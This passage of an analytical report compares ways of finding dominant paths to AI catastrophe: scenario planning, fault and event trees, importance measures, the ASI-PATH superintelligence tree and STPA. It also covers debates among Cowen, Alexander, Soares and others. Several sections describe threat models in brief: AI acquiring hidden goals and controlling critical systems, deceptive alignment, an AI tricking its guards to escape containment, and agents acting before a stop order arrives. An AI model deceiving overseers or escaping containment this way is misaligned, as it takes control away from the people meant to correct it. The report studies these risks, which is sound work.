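Scenario planners use several contrasting futures from the start. The AI Futures Project distinguishes this from its own method, which tests and strengthens one plan at a time. Scenario planning became famous at Royal Dutch/Shell in the early 1970s, when Pierre Wack, a planner there, gave managers contrasting accounts of the oil market. In one, producing countries restricted supply and prices rose sharply, as happened in late 1973. Wack later explained in the Harvard Business Review that he had tried to separate what was already bound to happen from what was still uncertain. For example, once heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, a flood downstream will follow within days. He wanted to change how managers saw their business more than to give them a better forecast.

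Convergence Analysis, a research group, proposes the same approach for AI because forecasting has done poorly there. It cites a 2019 tournament on AI progress in which forecasters only narrowly beat chance, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and skilled forecasters debated for months without converging on the risk from AI. Under its proposal, planners would choose a few important unknowns, such as how soon very advanced AI arrives and how hard it is to make safe. Three possible values for each of these two would give nine scenarios. The planners would then ask how a strategy would perform in each scenario, both against "threat models" (close to what this report calls failure paths) and as a route to a "theory of victory" (an account of how the world avoids catastrophe).

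The number of scenarios soon becomes unmanageable. Convergence Analysis describes a study of EU competition law with 486 possible combinations, and another study with more than 15 million. The second team used expert forecasts and a computer method to reduce its combinations to four scenarios. Convergence Analysis warns that these four predict the future only as well as the forecasts behind them. It also expects most strategies to work in some scenarios and fail in others, so planners will have to decide which group is more likely. It therefore recommends using scenario planning alongside forecasting, partly to find the right questions to forecast.

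### The UK government's five futures

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June, is a large official example. Its authors built five futures from six "critical uncertainties", which are factors that matter a great deal to the future of AI and whose outcome is highly uncertain:

- how capable AI becomes
- who develops it and who has access
- how secure and controllable it is
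- how widely people adopt it
- how many workers it displaces
- how far countries cooperate

Five of these originated in a set the office developed in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts. The team gave each uncertainty two extreme outcomes, which produced 32 combinations. They discarded those that seemed implausible or incoherent, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. The team worked quickly to be ready for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, according to the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024). They deliberately left out largely favourable futures so that every scenario would give policymakers a problem to solve.

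In the 2026 update, the office kept the main uncertainties and rewrote the evidence behind them. After reviewers commented, the team separated job losses from adoption, because AI can spread widely without replacing many workers. They moved limits on computing power and data into the capability category and changed "safety" to "security". They also added a more hopeful future, Augmented Growth, to balance the set.

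| Future | AI progress by 2030 | Security | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | Defences contain most harms | Job losses in certain roles and sectors |
| Open Frontier | Slows | Widespread misuse, with attackers generally ahead | Considerable job losses |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | Mostly secure systems under shared standards | Some job losses, many new jobs |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | Generally safe systems, but serious misuse | Unemployment as high as in a recession |
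| Take-Off | Accelerates sharply | AI systems with hidden goals control critical systems | Unemployment above recession levels |

Take-Off follows much the same failure path as *AI 2027*. A leading AI system acquires hidden goals in training, concerns about it emerge in a leaked memo, and its operators dismiss them because they are in a race. This path is central to the AI Futures Project's story, whereas Take-Off is one of five futures the UK office describes.

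The office doesn't estimate how likely its scenarios are, because it holds that more data or calculation cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty. Its inclusion of Take-Off therefore doesn't imply a one-in-five chance. The experts who picked the original five scenarios chose them for variety rather than probability, and a varied set helps test whether a policy fails under unfamiliar conditions.

A forecaster would need to know how likely each future is, and how likely a catastrophe would be within it, to work out which future carries the most catastrophic risk. If, to use invented numbers, Take-Off had a 5% chance of happening and would bring a 30% chance of catastrophe, it would contribute 1.5 percentage points to the total risk. If Open Frontier had a 40% chance of happening and would bring a 4% chance of catastrophe, it would contribute slightly more, 1.6 points, even though it looks much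 less dangerous. Adding up such figures for all five of the office's futures would not give a reliable total, because the futures overlap and the world could move from one to another before 2030.

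## The case for fault trees and quantified risk models

Risk analysts agree with scenario writers that a forecaster has to trace how harm would come about, but they also want a probability for each step. Touzet and colleagues treat tracing the steps and estimating their probabilities as parts of the same task. Most of them work at SaferAI, which builds quantified models of AI risk.

An estimate without a scenario is hard to check or improve. Suppose an expert puts the chance of a catastrophic AI-enabled cyberattack at 5%. If a company then introduces a better filter, nobody can work out how far the figure should fall, because it doesn't show how much of the risk comes from attacks that would have to get past the filter. If the expert had given separate estimates for getting access to the model, breaking into the target and causing damage, others could compare each one with past incidents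 or experiments and revise only the estimate for the step that had changed.

A scenario without estimates gives no basis for deciding what to do first. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* finds that most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative, which makes it hard to choose between safeguards or set limits on acceptable risk.

Touzet and colleagues warn that people give too much weight to figures that look precise, and that a figure is only as good as its assumptions. They don't claim that numbers are more accurate than words. For example, an analyst who assumes that every phishing attack has the same chance of success would underestimate the risk that one eventually gets through, because attackers learn from their failures. Writing the assumption down lets a critic find it and change it.

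### Working backwards with a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that traces a disaster back to the combinations of failures that would cause it. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) calls the disaster the "top event". The analyst asks what could directly cause it, then what could cause each of those causes, and stops at "basic events", which the tree doesn't explain further.

NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) advises analysts to trace a failure back one step at a time. If a machine receives no signal, the immediate cause is that the part before it sent none. That part may have received no signal, or it may have received one and failed to pass it on. An analyst who jumped straight to the missing input would overlook the possibility that the part itself had failed.

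Gates connect each event to its causes. With an AND gate, the event happens only if all its causes occur, as in a conjunctive risk. With an OR gate, any one cause is enough, as in a disjunctive risk.

The choice of gates can change a tree's meaning. Touzet and colleagues sketch a tree for an AI-enabled disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. The causes are convincing fake media, human overseers who miss the fakes, targeted delivery to persuadable voters, and amplification by a platform's algorithms. The sketch links these causes with one AND gate and two OR gates but doesn't show how they group. On the most sensible reading, the campaign needs convincing fakes, overseers who miss them, and either targeted delivery or amplification. If amplification instead fed the top event directly through an OR gate, the tree would imply that amplification could destabilise the election even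 without any fake media.

Once the gates are right, the analyst can list the minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of failures that is enough to cause the top event, so removing any one of its members would prevent the disaster by that route. The election tree has two:

- fake media, missed detection and targeted delivery
- fake media, missed detection and amplification

Both cut sets contain the fakes and the failure to detect them, so reliable detection would block both routes, while a ban on targeted delivery would leave the amplification route open. A cut set is similar to a failure path, but it usually omits the order of events.

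Large trees can have more than a million minimal cut sets. Software ranks them by probability and often ignores any below a cutoff such as one in a trillion. The method mainly appeals to someone looking for a dominant path because it compares combinations of failures that nobody would have time to write up as stories.

More detail doesn't always help. NASA finds that analysts more often make fault trees too deep than too shallow. A valve may have over 100 parts, but there is little point in giving each one a branch if good data exist only for the whole valve. Likewise, someone who can roughly estimate how often an AI company's monitoring misses an attack may have no basis for dividing that estimate among a dozen causes.

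### Working forwards with an event tree

An event tree starts with one event and traces what could follow. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, a company first releases, without adequate safeguards, a model that can create convincing phishing schemes. The tree then branches on whether criminals adapt the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method, and whether the attackers compromise critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from minor disruption to widespread failure of the power grid.

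The analyst finds the probability of an outcome by multiplying the probabilities along the branches that lead to it. In an example with invented numbers, criminals adapt the model 30% of the time, defences then miss the attack 20% of the time, and 10% of the missed attacks bring down the grid, so the chance of a grid failure is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.6%.

Analysts often use event trees and fault trees together, as in the 1975 US study of reactor accidents that made both well known. In the parachute example from the NRC's glossary, the event tree has a branch on which the reserve parachute fails. A fault tree attached to that branch traces the failure to causes such as a tangled chute, a broken rip cord or a dead battery. In the phishing example, a fault tree could show how the defences might miss the attack. A "bow-tie" diagram combines the two methods, with a critical event in the middle,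 its causes on the left and its consequences on the right.

### Measuring how much each failure contributes

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are two routes to a disaster. On the deployment route, a company deploys a dangerous model (a 10% chance) and its monitoring fails (20%). On the theft route, someone steals a model's weights (1%), the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and then misuses them (50%). The tree has an OR gate at the top and an AND gate for each route.

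If the failures are independent, the deployment route has a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, and the theft route has a probability of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5%. Adding them gives 2.5%, slightly above the exact figure of 2.49%, because the sum double-counts cases where both routes occur. NASA considers simple addition accurate enough when the probabilities are small.

Analysts use importance measures to compare the contributions of different failures. A common one is the Fussell-Vesely measure, which EPRI's *CSA Tutorial* (2026), a set of training slides from an American electricity research institute, describes as the fraction of risk that involves a particular failure. The formula is

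FV = (P_B − P_0) / P_B

where P_B is the current probability of the disaster and P_0 is what the probability would be if that failure never happened. With perfect monitoring, only the theft route would remain, so P_0 would be 0.5% and the score for monitoring failure would be (2.49 − 0.5) / 2.49, or about 80%. For a whole cut set, the analyst can divide its probability by the total, which again gives the deployment route about 80% of the risk. That makes it a dominant path.

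Scores for individual failures can add up to more than 100%. Deploying the dangerous model also scores about 80%, because the deployment route needs both failures. A company could remove that share of the risk by preventing either failure.

A low score can also mislead. The theft route accounts for only 20% of the risk because the company's security keeps the chance of theft at 1%. If theft were certain, the probability of disaster would be about 51%. If the company cut its security budget because theft had a low score, theft could become the largest danger.

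*Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), by the US Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, identifies further problems with these measures. A group of parts may matter even when no single part does, which is important if one decision affects them all. Gaps in the model distort the scores. The cutoffs are also somewhat arbitrary. In one scheme, a Fussell-Vesely score above 10% put a part in the highest category, while other schemes used different numbers.

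### One cause behind two failures

The calculation above assumed that the failures were independent. Now suppose there is a 3% chance that a flawed safety test leads the company to believe its dangerous model is harmless. Because of that belief, the company deploys the model and barely monitors it. The flawed test undermines two safeguards, as did the careless person who packed both parachutes. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

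The flawed test is a minimal cut set by itself. The total probability becomes 1 − (0.9751 × 0.97), or about 5.4%, more than twice the earlier figure.

| Cut set | Probability | Share of risk before | Share of risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model deployed and monitoring fails, independently | 2% | 80% | 37% |
| Weights stolen and misused | 0.5% | 20% | 9% |
| Flawed safety test causes both deployment and monitoring failure | 3% | – | 55% |

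(The shares in the last column add up to slightly more than 100% because more than one cut set can occur.)

The flawed test is now the largest contributor to the risk, though its probability is small next to the 20% chance of monitoring failure. The best remedy also changes. Before the analyst added the test, halving the chance of monitoring failure would have cut the total risk by 40%. Halving the independent failures now cuts it by only 18%, from 5.4% to about 4.5%, while halving the chance of a flawed test cuts it to just under 4%.

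Good records of each failure would not have revealed the problem. In this example, the company deploys a dangerous model 12.7% of the time, counting both causes, and its monitoring fails 22.4% of the time. An analyst who multiplied those figures would expect the two to coincide 2.8% of the time, but they coincide 4.9% of the time. To find the shared cause, the analyst has to check whether one event could trigger everything below each AND gate. NASA recommends checking minimal cut sets for this kind of shared weakness.

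Touzet and colleagues suggest modelling such links with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows connect events that affect one another, and each event's probability depends on the events upstream. In the example, it would show that monitoring fails 39% of the time when the company has deployed a dangerous model. The analyst still has to decide where the arrows go, a strong assumption that may be hard to test. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* adds that larger networks are harder to compute and that experts struggle to supply well-calibrated numbers for them.

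Analysts can at least show how much their uncertainty matters. In a Monte Carlo simulation, they replace each number with a range and run the model thousands of times, drawing new values each time. For example, if the chance of a flawed test could be anywhere from 0.3% to 10%, it might be the smallest of the three contributors or account for more than 80% of the risk. Analysts would miss this if they looked only at the average, but from the spread of results they can see that research on safety tests could change the ranking.

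Some analysts prefer broad bands to exact figures. Touzet and colleagues describe a proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues that sorts risks into nine bands of likelihood and six of severity, with "globally catastrophic" as the highest severity. Bands avoid false precision, but analysts can't use them to rank two risks in the same band.

### ASI-PATH, a fault tree for superintelligence

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) applies these methods to one type of AI disaster. Its model, ASI-PATH, covers cases in which humans build a "seed AI" that can repeatedly improve itself, and the AI becomes far more intelligent than humans, gains enough power to dominate the world and uses it to cause a global catastrophe. The model leaves out other dangers, such as criminals misusing a less capable system.

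At the top is an AND gate, since the AI must both gain that power and act unsafely. Three conditions must hold for it to gain power:

- self-improvement can lead to superintelligence
- humans build a seed AI
- attempts to contain it fail

Another three must hold for it to act unsafely:

- human attempts to give it safe goals fail
- it doesn't make its own goals safe
- nothing deters it

All six are necessary, as with the six conditions in Carlsmith's later report. Reliably preventing any one of them would therefore prevent this type of catastrophe.

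Below these conditions, the tree branches by type of seed AI, which might have a new design or copy a whole human brain. The new designs include one with general human-level ability and one that is below human level at most things but excellent at AI research. Barrett and Baum wrote before large language models became the main approach to advanced AI, and the tree has no branch named for them. An analyst would have to fit them into one of the existing designs or use a catch-all branch for other kinds of seed AI.

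The containment branch covers both limits on the AI's self-improvement and measures to contain a superintelligence once it exists. The paper joins these with "or" in one sentence and "and" in the next. "And" fits the scenario better, because a superintelligence that remained contained would not have the power to dominate the world. The slip might do little harm in a prose argument, but it would matter a great deal once someone put numbers into the tree.

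For safe goals, Barrett and Baum admit that they don't know which gates to use. Developers might build four kinds of safety measure into the seed AI:

- safe goals
- goals that stay the same as the AI improves
- openness to further training
- some other measure

If any one of the four measures is enough to keep the AI safe, all four must fail before it is unsafe, which calls for an AND gate. If all four are needed, a single failure makes the AI unsafe, which calls for an OR gate. The paper labels the gate "AND/OR?" and suggests assigning a probability to each possibility. If each measure independently has a 30% chance of failing, the chance of overall failure is 0.8% with an AND gate and 76% with an OR gate. Better estimates for the individual measures would help little until researchers knew which gate was right.

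Barrett and Baum also attach five interventions to the tree:

| Intervention | Where it acts | Possible difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Boards that review risky research | Building a seed AI, or running a superintelligence without containment | Boards may misjudge projects or miss secret ones |
| More safety research | Human attempts to give the AI safe goals | It may be unclear whether a project raises or lowers the risk |
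| Enhancing human abilities | Slow self-improvement, which gives people time to keep up | The technology may arrive too late, or enhanced people may build unsafe AI |
| Confining the AI | Its escape from containment | The AI may trick the people guarding it |
| Using other AIs to restrain it | Its escape from containment | The other AIs must be able and motivated to do so |

Barrett and Baum did not estimate any probabilities for ASI-PATH. They considered many of the values highly uncertain and thought that rigorous estimates would take much more research. ASI-PATH therefore has no ranking of cut sets and no estimate of how much each intervention would help. Barrett and Baum argue that the uncertainty is a reason to include numbers carefully rather than omit them.

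Anyone who quantifies the tree will also have to account for dependence between its branches. According to the paper, if humans build a seed AI early, slower hardware and software may make its self-improvement slower and easier to contain. But researchers would also have had less time to work out how to give it safe goals. The date when the AI is built affects both halves of the tree, so an analyst can't estimate the six conditions separately and multiply them.

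### When every part works as intended

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, looks for unsafe interactions even when no component has failed. It treats safety as a problem of control and belongs to an approach developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, who argues that nobody can establish that a system is safe by checking its parts one at a time. The analysis has four steps:

1. Decide which losses to prevent and which states of the system could lead to them.
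2. Draw the system as a set of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback.
3. For each command, ask whether it would be unsafe to omit it, to give it in the wrong circumstances, to give it too early or too late, or to apply it for the wrong length of time.
4. Work out what could lead a controller to do this.

Several researchers have recently tried STPA on AI. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied it to a published plan for keeping an AI system under control and concluded that the method can find causes that less structured methods may miss. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett (not the Barrett of ASI-PATH), Bruvere and colleagues (2025) added a set of AI-related prompts and tested them on an example in which an intelligence agency uses AI agents to monitor chats. Their framework covers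 a simple system with one controller, not systems of several AI agents, and they leave open whether it would work for a superintelligence.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) studies a generic AI company whose engineers use AI agents to write code, with safeguards reconstructed from public documents. In one scenario, the safety team sees that an agent is dangerous and orders it to stop, but the order comes after the agent has done the damage. The monitoring system may have worked and the team may have made the right decision, but the approval process, or a delay in passing on the warning, held up the order for too long.

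They also used a related method that looks at how ordinary work can wear down safeguards. The company's policies affect its engineers, agents, code review and monitoring at once. Over several months, staff might allow more exceptions, drop alerts that never turn up a problem and leave the review rules unchanged while the amount of code grows. Each decision could be reasonable, but together they would weaken several safeguards, until a problem that one of them should have caught gets past them all.

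### Can a fault tree include these failures?

Carlucci and colleagues object that fault trees, event trees and bow-ties trace accidents to the failure of individual parts. These methods can therefore miss dangers that come from interactions, and they assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* argues that traditional risk assessment works best when engineers can specify the possible failures in advance, but language models work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide their own errors.

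Defenders of fault trees can reply that a good tree covers more than broken parts. NASA's handbook includes "command faults", in which a part works properly but at the wrong time or place. For example, a warhead's arming device might close too soon because it received a bad signal. The handbook also has a gate for events that cause harm only in a particular order, so an analyst could include an agent doing its damage before the order to stop. The analyst could also include the policy drift as a common cause, like the flawed safety test.

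This reply shows that a tree can include many of these failures, but the analyst still has to think of them first. NASA says analysts have often left out command faults through "shortcut thinking". An STPA analyst goes through every command and asks what would happen if it came too late, and so is more likely to notice the problem.

Some interactions also fit poorly into a tree. Carlucci and colleagues describe a loop in which an AI agent writes code, the company adds that code to its software, and the agent then uses the software as a guide for its next task. If the agent has a systematic bias, the bias may gradually spread into the tests and examples that reviewers rely on. A standard fault tree can't contain a loop, so the analyst would have to cut the loop at some point and reduce a gradual change to a yes-or-no event, such as "reviewers no longer notice the bias".

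STPA doesn't show which of the dangers it finds matter most. Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank theirs because the public record lacks data on how often things go wrong and with what consequences. They also doubt that anyone can yet quantify loss of control. Analysts have standard ways of dividing a cyberattack into steps, which SaferAI has used in its models, but they have none for loss of control and no past catastrophe to learn from.

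Analysts could still use the two methods together, STPA to find possible failures and a fault tree to compare them. Carlucci and colleagues expect someone inside an AI company, with access to records of incidents, monitoring and code review, to rank the failures. Without those records, an analyst could add policy drift to a tree as a common cause but would have to guess its probability, and that guess could determine which path appeared to dominate.

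## The case that no single failure path is decisive

Cataloguers, scenario writers and risk analysts all hope to learn which failure paths matter most. Some people doubt that any single path is decisive, but they draw opposite conclusions about the danger. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, thinks the future is too uncertain for any particular story of AI catastrophe to justify much alarm. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks catastrophe is very likely because so many paths lead to it.

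### Cowen's radical agnosticism

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), Cowen writes that most Americans alive today have never lived through radical technological change, and that AI is about to end that. He argues that nobody foresaw where earlier such changes would lead. The printing press made possible both the scientific revolution and the writings of Lenin and Hitler, and people in Gutenberg's time had no real idea that either was coming. He says the same of fossil fuels. He thinks people can predict the short-term effects of such technologies, though imperfectly, but that no one is good at predicting their long-term effects.

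He therefore responds to forecasts of extinction with "radical agnosticism", the view that "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely". He considers extinction caused by AI a distant possibility, but he says the same of every other future anyone might imagine, and he doesn't think people should be very impressed that extinction is among them. He still supports work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and he has funded some of it.

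Cowen also distrusts long chains of reasoning about the risk. He argues that it is easier to destroy than to create, and much easier to describe destruction than to explain how a society full of AI would hold together. Someone who imagines the future from scratch will therefore become more pessimistic the longer they reason about it. If Cowen is right, this bias would affect anyone who writes a scenario month by month until it reaches an ending.

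Cowen also advises going ahead with AI because he thinks the calm of recent decades is ending with or without it. He imagines a critic asking who would board a plane without knowing whether it could land, and answers that nobody has the option of staying on the ground. In his view, the choice is whether to get something in return for the upheaval. He expects immense benefits from AI, would rather the United States led than China, and sees no realistic prospect of international cooperation.

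### Alexander's starship

Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote *AI 2027* for its authors, replied in the Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because nobody knows what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. The situation would be extremely uncertain, but hardly anyone would conclude that the ship was nothing to worry about.

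Alexander considers stronger versions of Cowen's argument and rejects each one. Cowen might mean that new technologies have a good record, since humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since it took up farming. Alexander replies that a more intelligent species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, as *Homo erectus* replaced *Homo habilis*. The risk would be near 0% by the first comparison and near 100% by the second, and Cowen gives no reason to prefer either. Cowen might also mean that we can dismiss a danger until someone proves it. Alexander compares this to doctors saying early in the COVID-19 pandemic that there was no evidence of the virus spreading between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

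In his reply, Alexander quotes Cowen on unpredictability and then on taking the plunge, but leaves out the paragraphs in between, where Cowen argues that standing still is impossible. Those paragraphs give a reason for going ahead that doesn't depend on the fallacy. But they don't support the claim that extinction is too distant to be impressive, and a person choosing between two dangerous courses still needs some idea of how dangerous each one is.

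### Why counting outcomes fails

Alexander's remaining version of the argument relies on counting possibilities. If the starship could do 100 things and only one of them is to kill everybody, the risk might seem to be 1%.

The trouble is that the number of outcomes depends on how finely someone describes them. Suppose a forecaster lists four: the aliens help humanity, study it, ignore it or kill it. Equal shares would put the risk at 25%. If the forecaster now divides "study" into 97 kinds of research, the list has 100 entries and the risk falls to 1%. Dividing "kill" into 97 methods instead would raise it to 97%. Nothing about the ship has changed. Equal shares make sense for the faces of a die because the faces are physically alike, but nothing makes the entries on a list of futures alike in the same way. (People's estimates tend to drift towards equal shares even when they aren't counting,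 an effect known as partition dependence.)

Cowen's premise can be true while his conclusion is false. If there were 1,000 detailed and equally likely futures, with human extinction in 300 of them, each specific future, good or bad, would be very unlikely, at 0.1%, but the risk of extinction would be 30%.

Alexander proposes that someone with no information about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, but this rule also depends on how outcomes are counted. Extinction gets 50% if the possible outcomes are extinction and no extinction, but a third if they are extinction, heavy losses and neither. He doesn't use the rule to estimate the risk from AI, which he puts at 33% after much thought. A lack of information doesn't by itself justify that estimate or a lower one.

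Not knowing how large the risk is may still be a reason to act. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) admits that he doesn't know how worried to be. He concludes that more people should study the question, and he has joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He reasons that if mathematicians lowered the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average. This calculation requires some confidence that the mathematicians would help, but not an estimate of the total risk.

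### What Cowen has said since

Cowen did not withdraw the argument. The Free Press reprinted his essay in May 2023 as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, with the disputed passage intact. In other comments, however, he has put more weight on the burden of proof.

In an April 2023 post on Marginal Revolution, Tyler Cowen asked for a refereed paper in a leading journal with a formal model showing that the risk is high. He argued that if the chance of catastrophe were 99%, 80% or even 30%, somebody should be able to model the basic mechanics. He accepted that the lack of such a paper didn't make the claims wrong. Richard Ngo, who then worked on governance at OpenAI, agreed that alignment researchers had not tried hard enough to write formal papers, but he doubted that a formal model would shed much light. He thought it was enough to show that AI systems with the wrong aims might credibly seek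 power. People who accepted that, he argued, should want more research whether they put the risk at 10% or 90%.

Barrett and Baum's 2017 fault tree had already partly provided what Cowen wanted, though without probabilities. Economists have since studied the subject too. The newsletter Faster, Please! discusses a paper by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner on extinction risk and economic growth under advanced AI.

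In later answers, Cowen kept the burden of proof on people worried about AI risk. In an interview he described in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he argued that they needed a more convincing case and were too willing to give the state more power over an uncertain danger. At the end of 2025, on his podcast *Conversations with Tyler*, he added that market prices and the views of most superforecasters counted against their case. He offered climate science as a model, saying that peer review had confirmed the case for warming but shown that claims about its rising costs were much weaker.

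This is closer to what Alexander had asked for, because it offers specific evidence that the risk is low. But it is hard to reconcile with the 2023 post, because if no one can foresee the effects of a radical technology, traders and superforecasters can't either. Share prices may be especially uninformative about extinction, since nobody could collect on a bet that it would happen. Interest rates are harder to dismiss, because people who expected the world to end soon would have less reason to save, and borrowers would have to offer them higher rates. In autumn 2026, Shapira was still debating Cowen's question, "why don't you short the market?", in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, and titled the part on interest rates "Where Cowen Has Me".

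### Soares's narrow course

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares, writing as So8res (2022), argues that most possible futures end in ruin and that survival requires a long run of successes. He thinks people have this backwards, and says readers often take him to be predicting one narrow, improbable disaster. He puts the chance of ruin from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities, above 90% within the lifetimes of people now living.

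His simplified model has three groups of requirements. First, the state of the world has to permit a good outcome. For example, a leading organisation has to know of a workable plan and have time to carry it out. Second, researchers have to solve the technical alignment problem and notice every lethal difficulty early enough to deal with it. Third, the organisation that builds AGI has to be run well enough to tell real solutions from fake ones, heed warning signs and keep its methods from leaking.

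If survival depends on meeting all of these requirements, failing to meet any one of them is enough for disaster. With ten independent requirements, each 80% likely to be met, the chance of meeting all ten would be about 11%.

Soares has criticised others for the multiple-stage fallacy, which makes an event look improbable by multiplying the probabilities of many stages, and he considers whether he has made the same mistake about survival. He agrees that his requirements for survival are correlated, because they all depend on how competently humanity handles AI. He expects humanity to handle it badly, partly because of the US government's early restrictions on private COVID testing. He also accepts that, because of this correlation, the chance of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence, however many requirements he adds.

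His figure of more than 90% therefore depends much more on that judgement than on the length of his list. If a single underlying fact determined whether all ten requirements in the example were met, the chance of survival would be 80% instead of 11%. Soares also notes that some requirements can substitute for others, since a very good technical solution might make up for poor coordination between countries.

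The list also assumes that a badly aligned AGI would be able to defeat humanity. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) supports part of this assumption with another disjunctive argument. An AI system that can do science and engineering might quickly outperform people because it is faster, is better at mathematics, or has some other advantage, and any one of these could be enough. This is a reason to expect such a system to do better research than humans, but taking over the world would require more steps, and those steps might be conjunctive.

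### Failures ranked by embarrassment

Alex Lawsen's 2023 post *AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment* describes five scenarios and ranks them by how ashamed humanity should be if each one happened. Lawsen sets the bar for catastrophe at the death of roughly 90% of the world's population.

| Scenario | What goes wrong | How embarrassing |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Someone uses a model's scientific knowledge for a catastrophic attack | Extremely: "we weren't even trying" |
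| Dangerous characters | A model imitating a hostile person does massive damage | About the same |
| Failed oversight without deception | People hand control to systems that seem to work well, and can't stop them when they cause harm | Comparable to climate change |
| Deceptive alignment | A model behaves well in training while it keeps different aims | Not terribly |
| Sudden self-improvement | A model's abilities outrun oversight that had been working | Hardly at all, if people had prepared seriously |

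Lawsen orders the failures to draw attention to those at the top, which forecasters may neglect because they look easy to prevent. The order does not reflect probability. Conjunctive accounts such as Carlsmith's may leave out some of these dangers.

An easy problem can still lead to catastrophe if one person's mistake is enough to cause it. Lawsen argues that safety then depends on whether the mistake is obvious to everyone who could make it. Suppose 20 developers could each release a dangerous model, and each has a 95% chance of recognising the danger. If they judge independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one will miss it.

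Lawsen says that the five scenarios in the table overlap and don't cover every possibility. An early draft put the first two in one section, and the last two would look extremely similar to anyone living through them because they differ mainly in mechanism. A reader could reasonably count three or four separate paths instead of five.

The scenarios can also affect one another. Developers who patch many visible failures may come to trust a model that is deceiving them. A war or pandemic could push many AI systems into conditions they never met in training, so they all fail at once while the people who should be watching them are busy with the emergency. In a comment under the post, Lawsen hoped to estimate how likely one scenario was to end in catastrophe if another turned out to be harmless or people had fully solved it. Without such estimates, nobody can say how much a sixth or seventh scenario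 would add to the total risk.

### Harms that combine

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh rejects the idea of a single decisive path for a different reason. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* distinguishes "decisive" catastrophes, which are abrupt, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, from "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms slowly cause a collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Household devices have become entry points for criminals. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and riots follow. People who no longer trust any source of information can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts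 grow into larger wars.

Earlier damage to the society explains most of this disaster, since the same cyberattack might have caused only a week of disruption in a healthier one. Classifying the disaster by its final trigger, as a cyberattack, would leave out that damage.

Soares describes a structure in which any one failure is enough, but here the danger comes from a combination of harms, none of which is enough alone. The difference matters when harms tend to occur together. With five harms, each with a 40% chance, if any one could cause a collapse, the risk would be 92% if the harms were independent but only 40% if they always occurred together. If a collapse needed at least four of the five, the risk would be about 9% if they were independent and 40% if they always occurred together. Connections between harms therefore lower the total risk in a disjunctive model and raise it in an accumulative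 one. Kasirzadeh's case depends on such connections, as when mass surveillance provokes resistance, which leads to more surveillance.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads quickly, but weaker evidence that a collapse would be permanent, since most of those economies recovered. A second objection is that nobody could track so many small interactions. Kasirzadeh accepts that the complexity is real and proposes a network of bodies that would watch different sectors and share warnings, much as financial regulators look for threats to the whole banking system. Sudden takeover by a superintelligence would call for something more centralised, like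 nuclear non-proliferation. The paper does not estimate how likely either kind of catastrophe is.

### Ten paths, or ten names for one

Suppose a forecaster lists ten paths to catastrophe and gives each a 7% chance of occurring. If the paths are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%.

Now suppose that all ten entries describe the same event under different names, such as "loss of control", "deceptive alignment" and "failure of oversight". The total risk is then 7%, and it would stay at 7% if the forecaster added another 50 descriptions of it.

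An intermediate possibility is that the paths share a cause. For example, the ten paths might be open only if the world handles AI carelessly, which has a 35% chance, and each path might then have a 20% chance of occurring, independently of the others. Each path would still have an overall probability of 7%.

| How the ten 7% paths are related | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No two can happen together | 70% |
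| They are independent | 52% |
| All require a careless world | 31% |
| They are ten descriptions of one path | 7% |

The forecaster's ten estimates are the same in every row, so the dispute between Cowen and Soares is as much about how far the paths depend on one another as about how many there are. Even if Cowen is right that each specific scenario is improbable, the total could be high, so he would need to show that the paths mostly overlap or that all of them together are still improbable. A long list doesn't show that the total is high either. In the third row, no number of extra paths could raise the risk above 35%, the chance of a careless world. Soares accepts the same kind of limit when he makes survival depend on humanity's competence.

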